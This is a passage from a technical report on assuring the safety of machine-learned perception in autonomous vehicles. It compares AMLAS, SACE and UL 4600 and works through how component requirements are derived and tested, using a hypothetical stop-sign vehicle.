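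In the 2021 version, the team also predicts what errors the model will make and records them in an "erroneous behaviour log". For instance, the model might lose a pedestrian behind a parked van for a few frames, and the system can ignore the gap because people do not vanish. The safety argument needs one claim that the system will detect dangerous errors and another that its response will be acceptable. For the stop-sign vehicle, evidence about the visibility monitor belongs under the first claim and evidence about the in-lane stop under the second.

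The 2025 paper calls for two kinds of monitoring after deployment. One of them, online monitoring, compares the component's performance with its safety requirements while the system is running, so that the system can switch to another component or mode if necessary. This is difficult for a detector because nobody labels the frames in a moving car, so the software cannot count the signs it has missed and has to rely on indirect signals such as visibility. Paterson and colleagues list how to develop suitable monitoring among the open questions.

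Offline monitoring checks for changes that might make the requirements themselves unsuitable. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support program for diagnosing prostate cancer that was already in clinical use when a new hazard was discovered. The program could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to revisit its initial hazard analysis, which had not included this hazard. The assumption at the top of an AMLAS argument can therefore prove wrong after every later stage is complete.

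### UL 4600 and the "item"

The first edition of UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already required a safety case built on claims, and its main example was cars and other light road vehicles. The third and most recent edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

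UL (2023) calls the subject of the safety case the "item", because a vehicle's safety may rely on infrastructure, services and support processes that people would not normally count as part of the vehicle. A cloud-based route planner belongs to the item if it helps to control the vehicle. The stop-sign vehicle has no stored map, so it relies on the town to keep signs upright, clean and clear of branches. A description of the signs might appear under AMLAS as context for a claim about the detector, but UL 4600 requires the developer to cover the signs' upkeep in the safety argument.

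UL 4600 contains lists of "prompt elements". The developer must consider every element and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. Topics in scope include misleading sensor data, biased training data, imprecise simulations and new types of object that appear on the roads after deployment. UL describes the lists as incomplete and expects design teams to add entries that suit their item and its ODD. It also says that meeting the requirements is necessary for an acceptable safety case but may not be sufficient.

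The vehicle does not have to provide full service in every situation on the lists. One of UL's examples is a fire where a crowd has spilled into the street, hoses lie across the road and injured people are calling driverless taxis to take them to hospital. A developer can exclude such scenes from the ODD, but then has to argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. A developer who uses maps to keep a vehicle off unpaved roads still has to explain how the maps will quickly reflect that a main road has lost its markings during repaving.

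### Snow outside the operating domain

UL's example of snow is similar to the stop-sign vehicle's problem with fog. A developer excludes snow from the ODD, but the safety case still covers it because unforecast snow may fall during a trip. The developer argues that the vehicle can end its trip with an in-lane stop in snow, and also argues, with evidence, that snow will be so rare where the vehicle is deployed that the extra risk from occasional in-lane stops is acceptable.

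When the second argument is applied to fog instead of snow, the safety claim depends on location. Suppose that unforecast thick fog forms on two days a year in one town and that each of 100 vehicles stops once on each of those days. The fleet would make 200 in-lane stops a year there, but 4,000 in a river valley with 40 such days. An argument that was sound for the town could therefore fail in the valley, even with the same detector, monitor and brakes.

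The risk depends on how much harm each stop causes as well as how rare stops are. That harm may be greater in fog than in light snow, so a developer could not simply copy the reasoning. False alarms in clear weather would add stops that the developer could not predict from weather records.

The rule behind the snow example also applies to redundancy, monitors and degraded modes (reduced ways of operating after a fault or outside the ODD). The scope of UL 4600 includes inaccurate sensor data and hardware and software failures, so the developer of the stop-sign vehicle has to argue that the risk is acceptable when mud covers the lens or the monitor's software crashes. The scope does not specify how many sensors a vehicle needs or what share of failures a monitor must catch. A second camera could support the argument, but it does not by itself establish that the risk is acceptable.

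### Credit for human supervision

UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle operates with nobody supervising it or ready to intervene. Its scope excludes any credit for a human driver, an on-board safety supervisor or a remote operator who takes part in the driving. People can still contribute in other roles, such as inspecting the vehicle, and the safety case must identify those contributions.

UL illustrates the boundary of the standard's scope with a vehicle that gives its driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control. The standard covers whether the vehicle always gives the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is long enough for the driver. A developer who relies on the driver therefore has to defend that part of the argument by other means.

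Drivers may need much longer. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), states that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car. At 60 km/h, the car would travel more than 580 metres in that time, nearly ten times the distance from which its camera can resolve a stop sign.

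The exclusion matters when a component moves between projects. In one example from the 2021 AMLAS guidance, a pedestrian detector is for use only in daylight, and the car returns control to a human driver when the light fades. The detector needs no requirement for darkness partly because the driver can take over. A team that installs the same detector in a driverless vehicle under UL 4600 can't rely on a driver, so it has to extend the requirement to darkness or provide another fallback. The team can't tell which is needed from the detector's rating or its old AMLAS argument.

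### Joining the component case to the vehicle case

AMLAS takes the vehicle into account, but it is still a method for components. Paterson and colleagues say it has to be combined with guidance on the wider system, such as SACE or ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions are inadequate for the conditions. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS, with the learned component's safety case fitting into the system's.

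SACE starts from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Its current version, from July 2026, has eight stages. Engineers first define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and decide what safe operation requires. They then derive safety requirements for each level of the design, justify the design and deal with failures it could introduce. The last two stages cover operation outside the intended context, then verification.

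The requirements stage supplies the safety requirements for the learned component that AMLAS takes as its starting point. Engineers break down a requirement such as "halt at every stop sign" into requirements for perception, planning and braking, and eventually for the detector. At each level, they argue that the new requirements preserve the intent of those above. In the wet-road example, a reviewer at this stage should ask which braking distance the engineers used.

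In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues also recommend that redundant components differ, for example by having separate teams develop them from different specifications, because identical components have the same limitations and will fail on the same inputs. They want a runtime monitor to be independent of the component it watches but allow it to take the same inputs. The visibility monitor could meet that description even though it shares the detector's camera, so independence in this sense does not rule out common-cause failures, and SACE expects developers to look for these throughout the safety process.

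SACE breaks the problem of operation outside the ODD into more parts than UL's snow example does. The developer has to show that the system detects when it is leaving the ODD, stays safe during the transition and has a safe way to operate afterwards. The boundary can be hard to detect. In the SACE guidance, a farm robot's ODD includes rain but not snow, and the robot cannot detect when sleet becomes snow. A car can use its wipers switching to their fast setting as the limit instead of measuring rainfall exactly, provided the switch happens before the rain exceeds what the ODD allows.

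The stop-sign vehicle's monitor uses visibility in a similar way. Patchy fog could make the estimate fluctuate around the limit, and SACE suggests treating a system in this position as outside the ODD for a minimum time. The example vehicle goes further and stays where it stopped. This prevents repeated stopping and starting, but the vehicle can obstruct the road after the fog has cleared.

The table compares the three frameworks.

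| | AMLAS | SACE | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the main claim | One learned component | One autonomous system | The item, including outside services it relies on |
| What the developer has to justify | That the component meets its allocated requirements | That the system is sufficiently safe inside and outside its operating context | That the risk is acceptable despite every prompt element and exclusion |
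| Tests of the whole vehicle | Outside the 2025 version | Part of the verification stage | Part of the evidence for the safety case |
| Human supervision of driving | Can reduce what the component must do | A possible fallback, with its own hazards | No credit |

None of the three sets the level of acceptable risk. AMLAS and SACE take it as an input, and UL leaves it to law and policy to decide what society will accept. A developer who claims under any of them that a vehicle is "acceptably safe" needs to state whose threshold the claim uses.

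### Where a rating fits

A maturity rating is most useful near the bottom of the tree, where the argument depends on whether the evidence is trustworthy. When engineers test the car in simulated fog because real fog is rare and dangerous, the results count only if the simulation resembles real fog closely enough. The AMLAS guidance (Hawkins et al., 2021) makes this a separate claim and warns that a robot mapping its surroundings can behave very differently in a simulator than in a real room, partly because simulators often handle sensor noise, such as laser reflections, poorly. SACE also requires a justification that simulation tools and models are valid enough for the claims that rest on them.

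PCMM scores suit this purpose, provided the validation experiments involved fog and a similar camera. The other ratings can support narrow claims of the same kind:

| Rating | Claim it can help to support | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| PCMM scores for the fog simulation | The simulation represents real fog well enough for these tests | Measured differences between simulated and real images |
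| MLTRL level of the detector | The developers followed a reviewed process | Test results against the detector's allocated requirements |
| Integration Readiness Level of the link from monitor to planner | An alarm reaches the planner correctly and in time | Evidence that the monitor raises the alarm when the detector fails |

A rating that involved independent review, as the top PCMM level does, also shows that someone else checked the work. SACE similarly requires a design review by someone independent of the design work, who may need to come from another organisation if the system is high-risk.

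The rating should not replace the top-level safety claim, because "the detector is at level 7" does not specify an environment, vehicle or hazard. UL 4600 has a sensible rule for the licences and training of people who operate or maintain a vehicle. A safety case can take credit for a qualification only to the degree that the procedure behind it provides objective evidence of ability. The same rule would give a detector's level some weight if it rests on tests the buyer can examine, but none if it rests on the supplier's opinion.

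### Context that exists only on paper

One objection is that a team can write down any context it likes. The environment box in an AMLAS tree might cite a report that nobody has checked against real road conditions. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a prototype drawing tool that creates the safety case automatically as engineers work through the activities. This saves labour, but it also makes a complete tree weak evidence that anyone has checked the documents it cites.

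In the worked example by Paterson and colleagues, one requirement is that the training images represent those from the vehicle's own camera. To show that they do, the paper states that the vehicle's camera is different from the one used for the training images but has comparable performance and the same resolution. That is enough for an illustration, but an assessor of a real car should ask for images of the same scenes from both cameras, including some in fog and low sun.

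*The Safety of Autonomy* says that generic guidance on autonomous systems generally lacks objective criteria for judging compliance. AMLAS and SACE are open to the same criticism where they call for "sufficient" evidence, since two competent assessors could disagree about what is sufficient.

AMLAS partly addresses this by allowing teams to add a separate argument for why each piece of context is adequate. Paterson and colleagues recommend that system safety engineers and machine learning developers work out the context together. However, they omit these arguments from the published trees for clarity, so a team can fill in every box without writing one. The deployment assumptions log is a better safeguard because it turns parts of the context into statements that tests and monitoring can contradict.

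SACE makes the justification of the context part of the main argument. Engineers have to show that they have listed, in enough detail, every feature of the environment that could affect safety. For an office robot, "walls" is too vague, because a laser scanner may not detect a translucent wall. Engineers can also compare their scenarios with records from systems already in operation to find situations they left out. Osborne and Hawkins explain in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that people rely on a human to react safely to the unexpected in a traditional system. Developers of an autonomous system therefore need greater confidence, before it operates, that they have understood the hazardous scenarios.

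Under UL 4600, a developer who excludes something from the operational design domain (ODD) must still address it in the safety argument. This makes it harder to avoid a problem by narrowing the ODD, although the argument can still be weak, and an assessor has to notice when it is.

There is little evidence yet on how well these safeguards work. Paterson and colleagues cite uses of AMLAS on a wildfire alert system, a pedestrian braking system and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. In the sepsis project, defining the scope and safety requirements was a significant challenge and required clinicians, developers and safety engineers to work closely together. This suggests that defining the context takes substantial work when a team takes it seriously, but it does not show that systems with an AMLAS safety case have fewer accidents.

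An assessor with limited time could start with the entries that are easiest to prove wrong. If thick fog forms on two days a year according to the safety case for the stop-sign vehicle, the assessor can check this against the local weather station's records. If the camera can resolve a sign from 60 metres according to the system description, they can park the car at that distance and look at the image.

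## Deriving the component's requirement from a vehicle hazard

AMLAS leaves the vehicle's engineers to derive the detector's safety requirements from the hazard that the vehicle fails to stop at a stop sign. The engineers translate a requirement about missed signs into one about camera frames, and then into a score that developers can test a model against. Each step can lose information about the hazard.

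### From missed signs to camera frames

In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues start with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving. Engineers might set this number by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing it by the number of stop signs the vehicle is expected to encounter over that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. With invented figures, if one miss is acceptable and the vehicle encounters 500 signs, the detector may miss one in 500, or 0.2 percent.

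In a town with twice as many signs, the limit for the same detector falls to 0.1 percent. The calculation also counts every miss equally, although running a sign at a busy crossing is more dangerous than running one at an empty junction. The comparison with human drivers may be too generous, because a driver who overlooks a sign can still notice a crossing car and brake, while an automated vehicle can do so only if its other functions allow it.

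Because the camera records each sign in many frames, engineers use the frame rate and the planner's rules to work out how many detections the vehicle needs for each sign. They also work out how far away the sign must be when the detector finds it, assuming the highest speed and the worst braking in bad conditions. From these factors, Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements:

- The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
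- The chance that it reports a stop sign that does not exist is below 1 percent in each frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

They do not publish figures for the earlier steps, so readers cannot check that 95 percent follows from an acceptable number of missed signs. The fast car described earlier could not meet the first requirement, because its camera cannot resolve a sign more than 60 metres away. Its engineers would have to fit a better camera, or lower the car's top speed and derive a shorter distance. The calculations below assume a better camera.

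A 1 percent limit on false detections would still allow 360 false signs an hour, because a camera running at ten frames a second takes 36,000 frames an hour. If the tracker accepts a sign only after three detections in a row, and false detections occur independently, about one false sign will get through every 28 hours. But if the detector mistakes a certain advertising board for a stop sign, it may do so in many consecutive frames, and the tracker will accept the board as a sign.

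### From frames to a score

Developers often score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real signs. The detector draws a box around each detection, and the box counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with the one a person drew around the same sign. The detector also gives each box a confidence value, and engineers choose the threshold this value must reach before the vehicle uses the box. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises the precision at all levels of recall in one number between 0 and 1, and mAP is the mean of that number over the types of object.

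Paterson and colleagues translate their three requirements into a single requirement that the mAP for stop signs be at least 0.90. They add that engineers must justify this figure by showing that the three original requirements still hold. To see why this is needed, suppose a detector never reports a false sign and finds the real sign in 90 percent of frames, but misses it in the rest whatever the threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, yet it misses the sign in twice as many frames as the 95 percent requirement allows.

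mAP can also fail to reflect the requirement on position, because it measures overlap in the image instead of metres on the road. If the software estimates distance from a sign's apparent size, a box that is 5 percent too small in each direction will make a sign 40 metres away seem to be 42 metres away. The box would still overlap the correct one by about 91 percent, normally an excellent match, but the 2-metre error exceeds the 1.2-metre limit and would make the car aim to stop 2 metres too late.

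The detector must also keep its mAP of 0.90 as conditions vary. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some are impossible. If a team calculates one score over its entire test set, good results in clear weather can hide a combination in which the detector hardly works. Paterson and colleagues say that how to define precise metrics for such requirements is an open question.

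### Same recall, different hazard

The most serious loss occurs when engineers replace signs with frames. Consider the car at 50 km/h on a wet road, where it can brake at 3 metres per second squared. It needs about 32 metres to stop, so if the detector can find a sign from 80 metres, the car covers 48 metres before it must start to brake. That takes about 3.4 seconds, or 34 frames. (Half a second of reaction time would use up five of them.)

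Suppose the detector misses the sign in 5 percent of frames, as the requirement allows. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all 34 frames is 0.05³⁴, or about 6 in 10⁴⁵, which is practically zero. But a sticker or an overhanging branch, like the mud in the shuttle example, can make the detector miss the same sign in every frame. If this happens at 5 percent of signs and the detector always finds the others, its recall per frame is still 95 percent, but the car runs one stop sign in twenty.

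| How the misses occur | Recall per frame | Signs missed in all 34 frames | Missed signs per 1,000 miles, if the car meets 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, in 5 percent of frames | 95 percent | Practically none | Practically none |
| In every frame for 1 percent of signs, and in about 4 percent of frames for the others | 95 percent | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| In every frame for 5 percent of signs, and never for the others | 95 percent | 1 in 20 | 25 |

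If the detector reports no false signs, its average precision is also about 0.95 in all three cases. A test set with one photograph of each sign cannot distinguish between them either, because only a sequence of frames can show whether a miss persists.

The figure of 95 percent is therefore hard to justify, since it could be too strict or too lax depending on whether misses are independent between frames. If the limit is one missed sign in 500 and misses are independent, a detector could find the sign in only 17 percent of frames and still meet the limit, provided the tracker needs only one detection. If misses persist for the whole approach, the detector would have to find the sign in 99.8 percent of frames.

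A safer requirement would set the detection rate per sign rather than per frame. For example, the detector might have to find at least 99.8 percent of signs, each in enough frames for the tracker to accept it before the car has to brake. Evidence for this is harder to collect. To be 95 percent confident that the detector meets the requirement, a team would need to test it on about 1,500 different signs, chosen to represent those the car will meet, without missing one. The 34 frames of each approach would count as a single trial.

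### Linking frames to crashes

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) observes that published safety cases often state a crash rate for the vehicle and a detection rate for the component without an argument connecting them. It provides a template for that argument, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). The template's top claim is that the probability of a crash caused by a perception error is below a set limit, assuming the rest of the vehicle works as designed.

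Engineers divide this limit among hazards. For each one they describe a driving situation and the sequence of perception errors that would make the vehicle behave dangerously in it. The risk from that hazard is the product of three quantities:

- how often the situation occurs
- how likely the sequence of errors is when it does
- how likely a crash is if both happen.

Engineers then work out the likelihood of the error sequence for each condition that affects perception, such as rain or crowded scenes. Finally, a formula relates the sequence to the error rate in single frames, which testers can measure. Part of the limit has to cover unlisted hazards. Salay and colleagues suggest that if engineers start from a US list of situations covering 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, the remaining 0.6 percent could be a basis for that part.

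The template's worked example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a detector that processes laser-scanner data at ten frames a second. Analysis and simulation showed that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can be enough to cause a collision. The tracker retains a vehicle until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. This is a more useful target than a general detection score because it counts only the vehicle directly ahead and includes the effect of the tracker. The tracker's memory would not help in the same way with a stop sign that the detector has never found.

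Salay and colleagues measured a miss rate of 5.2 percent in ordinary scenes and 4.5 percent in crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raised the rates to 6.7 and 11 percent. The margin for crowded scenes was much larger because the test set had only 67 such frames, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones. As a result, crowded scenes account for almost 90 percent of the calculated risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them. Testing more crowded frames could reduce the calculated risk without any change to the detector.

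The calculation gives at most one dangerous sequence in about 10,000 approaches. The example assumes a junction every 500 metres and a stopped vehicle at each one, so a car travelling at 40 km/h would make 80 approaches an hour. At that rate, the limit amounts to about one crash every 125 hours, which is far too many for a road vehicle. The figure is high partly because the calculation deliberately errs on the side of caution by treating every sequence of 14 misses as a crash. Developers can use the example to see which measurements and assumptions to improve, but it does not show that the car is safe.

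The result is too optimistic because it assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues accept this assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector will probably keep missing after the first miss. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were unusual in this way, the added risk would be ten times the total calculated risk. The template allows engineers to use a different formula for such cars, but someone has to identify them and find out how common they are.

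*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) derives the component's target from the vehicle's in another way, using hazard studies and fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident. The resulting requirement is a probability of misclassifying a random input, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in use. If an input is a single frame, engineers still have to work out how misses cluster across frames.

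### A traceable chain for lane keeping

According to *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), neither AMLAS nor SACE gives detailed guidance on how to write safety requirements for a learned component or show how they link to higher-level requirements. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) tries to do both for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane, using a learned component to detect the lane markings in camera images.

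| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | It stays within the safe part of the road, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception system | Its estimate of the car's position in the lane is not wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception system | It does not rely on earlier detections for longer than 0.94 seconds |
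| Learned model | Its accuracy is at least 0.889, its recall above 0.910 and its precision above 0.995 |

Unlike the stop-sign requirements in AMLAS, the requirements for the perception system limit how long an error may last. Engineers can also trace each number back to the vehicle hazard through a written justification. Shahbeigi and colleagues attach the model's requirements to named parts of the ODD, such as driving in rain, and add parts until they have covered every condition that matters to the model.

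The limit on duration disappears again at the level of the model, because accuracy, recall and precision are all averages over frames. To convert that limit into limits on these metrics, Shahbeigi and colleagues have to assume how errors in successive frames are related. Their limit of 0.798 for frames without a detection matches an assumption of independence, since 0.798 to the 94th power is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is the target.

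For detection errors, they assume that a failure becomes more likely as it continues, by a factor of 1.05 per frame, and conclude that the failure rate must start below 2.7 percent. Multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5 percent larger than the last, reproduces this figure. But the probability in that calculation passes 100 percent after about 75 frames, so the probability model is not valid. The resulting limit is stricter than it would be if failures were independent between frames, which would permit a rate of about 86 percent. The requirement therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody has measured.

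A failure rate below 2.7 percent would require an accuracy of at least 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues lower this to 0.889, citing architectural mitigations and validation results. The change allows four times as many errors, and they give no calculation to support it, though the rest of the derivation is quantitative. They also calculate the recall and precision limits from the stricter failure rate, so the final requirements use two different error allowances.

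A further requirement limits the average squared error in the position of the lane markings to 0.66 metres, the same number as the limit on the error in the car's estimated position. But squared errors are in square metres. A model that always placed both markings 0.8 metres too far to one side would pass, with an average squared error of 0.64 square metres, even though the car's estimated position would be wrong by more than 0.66 metres in every frame. A reviewer who checked only that each requirement was linked to the one above it would miss this.

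Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some failures, such as those caused by gaps in the training data, will persist until someone fixes them. They say that developers cannot deal with such failures through probabilities alone and must eliminate them. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the team has to repeat the safety process. If the stop-sign detector missed one type of sign in every frame, the team would have to reopen the derivation, even with recall still above 95 percent.

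### The same miss in different traffic

A requirement must also reflect where the vehicle is when perception fails. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car on multi-lane roads with intersections. The car is always in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The rates at which cars move between these states come from recordings of human drivers.

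Whenever the simulated car enters a braking state, its perception system may briefly miss the hazard. It always detects the hazard eventually, but perhaps too late to prevent an accident. Accidents at high speed count as serious and those at low speed as minor. In one set of experiments, Popov and colleagues made the planner perfect as long as the hazard was detected immediately. They let perception fail in either one of the four braking states or all four, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. They then calculated the chance of an accident over up to 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of continuous driving.

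When perception had a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 in all four states, the chance of a serious accident was about 0.1 percent and that of a minor accident 0.12 percent. Both were about ten times lower when the failure probability was 1 in 10,000. When perception failed in only one state, the same failure probability did more harm in fast driving between intersections than in fast driving through them. At low speed, failures at intersections did more harm.

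Exposure probably explains much of the difference at high speed. In the recordings, cars began to brake while travelling fast 2,870 times between intersections and twice within them. The result therefore does not show that overlooking a hazard at an intersection is less dangerous each time it happens. The order could change on roads with more intersections, or where a late detection at an intersection is more likely to lead to an accident. Popov and colleagues had no data on how often late detections lead to accidents, so they assumed values.

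They recommend first improving perception in fast driving between intersections. The results give requirements writers a reason to set separate limits for each driving situation. A detector for stopped vehicles could meet a single limit on its overall miss rate even if most of its misses occurred in fast driving. Stop signs need another set of weights, because the hazard arises only at junctions that have them.

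Planner failures also add to the risk. In another experiment, Popov and colleagues made perception perfect and gave the planner a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in every braking state. The chance of a serious accident rose to 1.2 percent, twelve times the figure for perception failures of 1 in 1,000. The two inputs are not directly comparable, because the planner's is a rate over time and perception's is a probability per hazard. But a team that works only on a stricter detector requirement may leave the larger risk unaddressed.

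### A requirement that stays with the system

Some safety requirements do not belong to the learned component. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, apply AMLAS to eight small satellites that look for fires. A neural network on each satellite marks the burning area in an image, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground. The system has four safety requirements:

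- It locates a fire to within 200 metres.
- It informs the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting.
- It identifies 95 percent of the active fires that its instrument records.
- It raises no more false alerts than an existing NASA service, which averages 52 a month.

Hawkins and colleagues allocate all of these to the network except the three-hour limit. How soon an alert arrives depends mainly on how often a satellite passes over and how long communication takes, so a better network could do little to meet the limit. According to the University of York's *2.2.1.2 Defining understanding requirements*, guidance from the same project, the three-hour limit stayed at system level because timely alerts need several satellites in orbit. The network has a separate limit of five seconds per image, so that it can keep up as the satellite passes over the ground at about 7 kilometres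 a second.

The separation is not complete, however. The network's scope excludes low-intensity fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. If the three hours begin when the fire starts, some of that time may pass before the fire is large enough to be in scope. If the network then misses the fire on one pass, the alert has to wait for another satellite. Whoever is responsible for the three-hour limit therefore needs to know the network's smallest detectable fire and its miss rate, even though the limit is not one of the network's requirements.

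In deriving the network's requirement, Hawkins and colleagues limit their system to 52 false alerts a month, to match a NASA service. But the NASA figure covers the whole United States, where the service detects about 5,000 fires a month, while their system is intended for Oregon. Relative to the number of real fires, 52 false alerts a month in one state could be far worse than the NASA service's performance.

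Testing a component can also create a new requirement for the system. The network was meant to cover urban land, but it reported so many false fires there that it failed the requirements on every urban image in the independent test set. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the safety case must record this as a limitation of use. The emergency services then need another way to detect fires in urban areas.

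In the stop-sign vehicle, the three-hour limit corresponds to a limit on the total time from camera frame to braking. The detector can have its own limit for processing a frame, but the tracker, planner and brakes also need limits, and someone has to check that the total leaves the vehicle enough distance to stop. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels another 1.4 metres for each extra tenth of a second.

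## Testing the component inside the control loop

Engineers cannot measure the time from camera frame to braking by testing the detector alone. Other failures appear only when the system's outputs control the vehicle, because a recording stays the same even if the car brakes late or drifts in its lane. Engineers need a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, to expose these failures.

### How errors grow in the loop

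If a learned steering policy points the car one degree too far to the right at 50 km/h, the car moves sideways by 24 centimetres a second. In an open-loop test, every frame comes from a recording in which a human driver kept to the middle of the lane, so the policy makes the same small error each time and scores well. In a closed loop, the errors add up. If nothing corrects them, a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane reaches the lane marking after about three and a half seconds.

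A good policy would steer back when the car drifts toward the edge of the lane. But many policies learn by copying human drivers, who seldom drift that far, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that such a policy's errors compound once it leaves the states the human drivers encountered. The usual remedies are to let the policy drive and have an expert supply the right action for the situations it gets into, or to record demonstrations that start from a disturbed position and return to the lane. An assessor can ask whether the training data include either kind of example.

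Although the stop-sign detector does not steer, its output also affects the images it receives later. In recordings of careful drivers, a car close to a stop sign is nearly always moving slowly. If the detector finds a sign late, the car will be close to the sign and still moving fast, and the sign may be blurred and near the edge of the image. Few training images look like that, so one late detection can make the next frames harder for the detector.

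Small errors can also build up when all the images are familiar. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that drives slightly too slowly and loses about 2 percent of its progress score over four seconds. On a longer route, it misses a green light, waits through the red, falls behind schedule and runs out of time. The paper proposes this "snowball effect" as a plausible mechanism but does not test it.

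In a closed-loop test, other road users react to the vehicle if the simulator models their reactions. In most open-loop tests, they follow their recorded paths whatever the vehicle does. If the stop-sign vehicle brakes hard for a sign that does not exist, the recorded car behind it cannot respond, so the test gives no evidence about rear-end collisions. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring rules of NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks planned paths against recordings of real traffic. NAVSIM ignores collisions that are not the vehicle's fault, such as those that happen while it is standing still. This rule is sensible because a recorded car will drive through anything that stops in front of it. But the rule also removes the stop-sign vehicle's second hazard, an unexpected stop, from the score.

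Testing against recorded traffic can favour both pushy and timid planners, according to Wang and colleagues. A planner that cuts in looks safe because the other car keeps to its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. A planner that keeps well away from everyone also scores well, although it might never find a gap in real traffic.

### Delay and compression

At 60 km/h, the fast car travels 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second. Guo and colleagues list the computing times of published planners, which range from 4 to 931 milliseconds on powerful graphics cards. The car's stopping distance of 43 metres assumes a total reaction time of half a second. If the planner alone took 931 milliseconds, the distance would rise to at least 50 metres. The camera can resolve a sign from 60 metres, so the computer would process at most one frame before the car had to brake, unless it worked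 on several frames at once.

A closed-loop test does not automatically expose the effect of computing delay, because many simulators can pause the simulated world while the model computes. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, ran the driving simulator CARLA this way, in steps of a tenth of a second. Guo and colleagues list a driving score of 64.2 for a planner that takes 931 milliseconds and 65.0 for their own, which takes 43 milliseconds. Such a small gap is hard to explain if the simulated traffic kept moving while the slower planner was computing. Testers who want to include delay have to add it to the simulation or connect the vehicle's own computer to the simulator.

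Developers often reduce delay by compressing the model, either storing its parameters at lower precision or training a small model to imitate a large one. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say that benchmark papers often underreport limits on computing time, memory and power. Their paper discusses the trade-off between speed and accuracy only in general terms, so a project team has to measure it on its own vehicle.

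Suppose compression makes the fast car's detector a tenth of a second quicker per frame, but the detector now finds signs only from 52 metres instead of 60. The time saved shortens the stopping distance by 1.7 metres, but the car is 8 metres closer to the sign when it first detects it. The number of frames available before braking falls from ten to six. If most signs in the test images are close to the camera, the detector's recall may hardly change, and the quicker processing will look like an improvement. Repeating the image tests on the on-board computer, as in the AMLAS example, can reveal the shorter range if the test set has enough distant signs. A closed-loop test also shows whether six frames are enough for the tracker to accept the sign.

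### When open-loop scores mislead

Closed-loop testing is slow, so developers would like an open-loop score that predicts its results. Wang and colleagues compared published results to look for one. Their closed-loop measure was the driving score from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes that each contain a hazard. Their simplest open-loop measure was displacement error, the distance between a planner's proposed path and the path an expert driver took.

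Displacement error did not predict the driving score across seven planners. The planner with the smallest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score, and the planner with the best score had an error of 0.92 metres. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 means a smaller error always goes with better driving and 0 means no relation. The seven pairs of figures in their table give −0.14. Neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few planners.

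A composite score from NAVSIM did much better. It combines collisions, staying on the road, closeness to a collision, comfort and progress over four seconds. Its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 across eight planners, compared with 0.45 for the collision part alone and 0.83 for the progress part.

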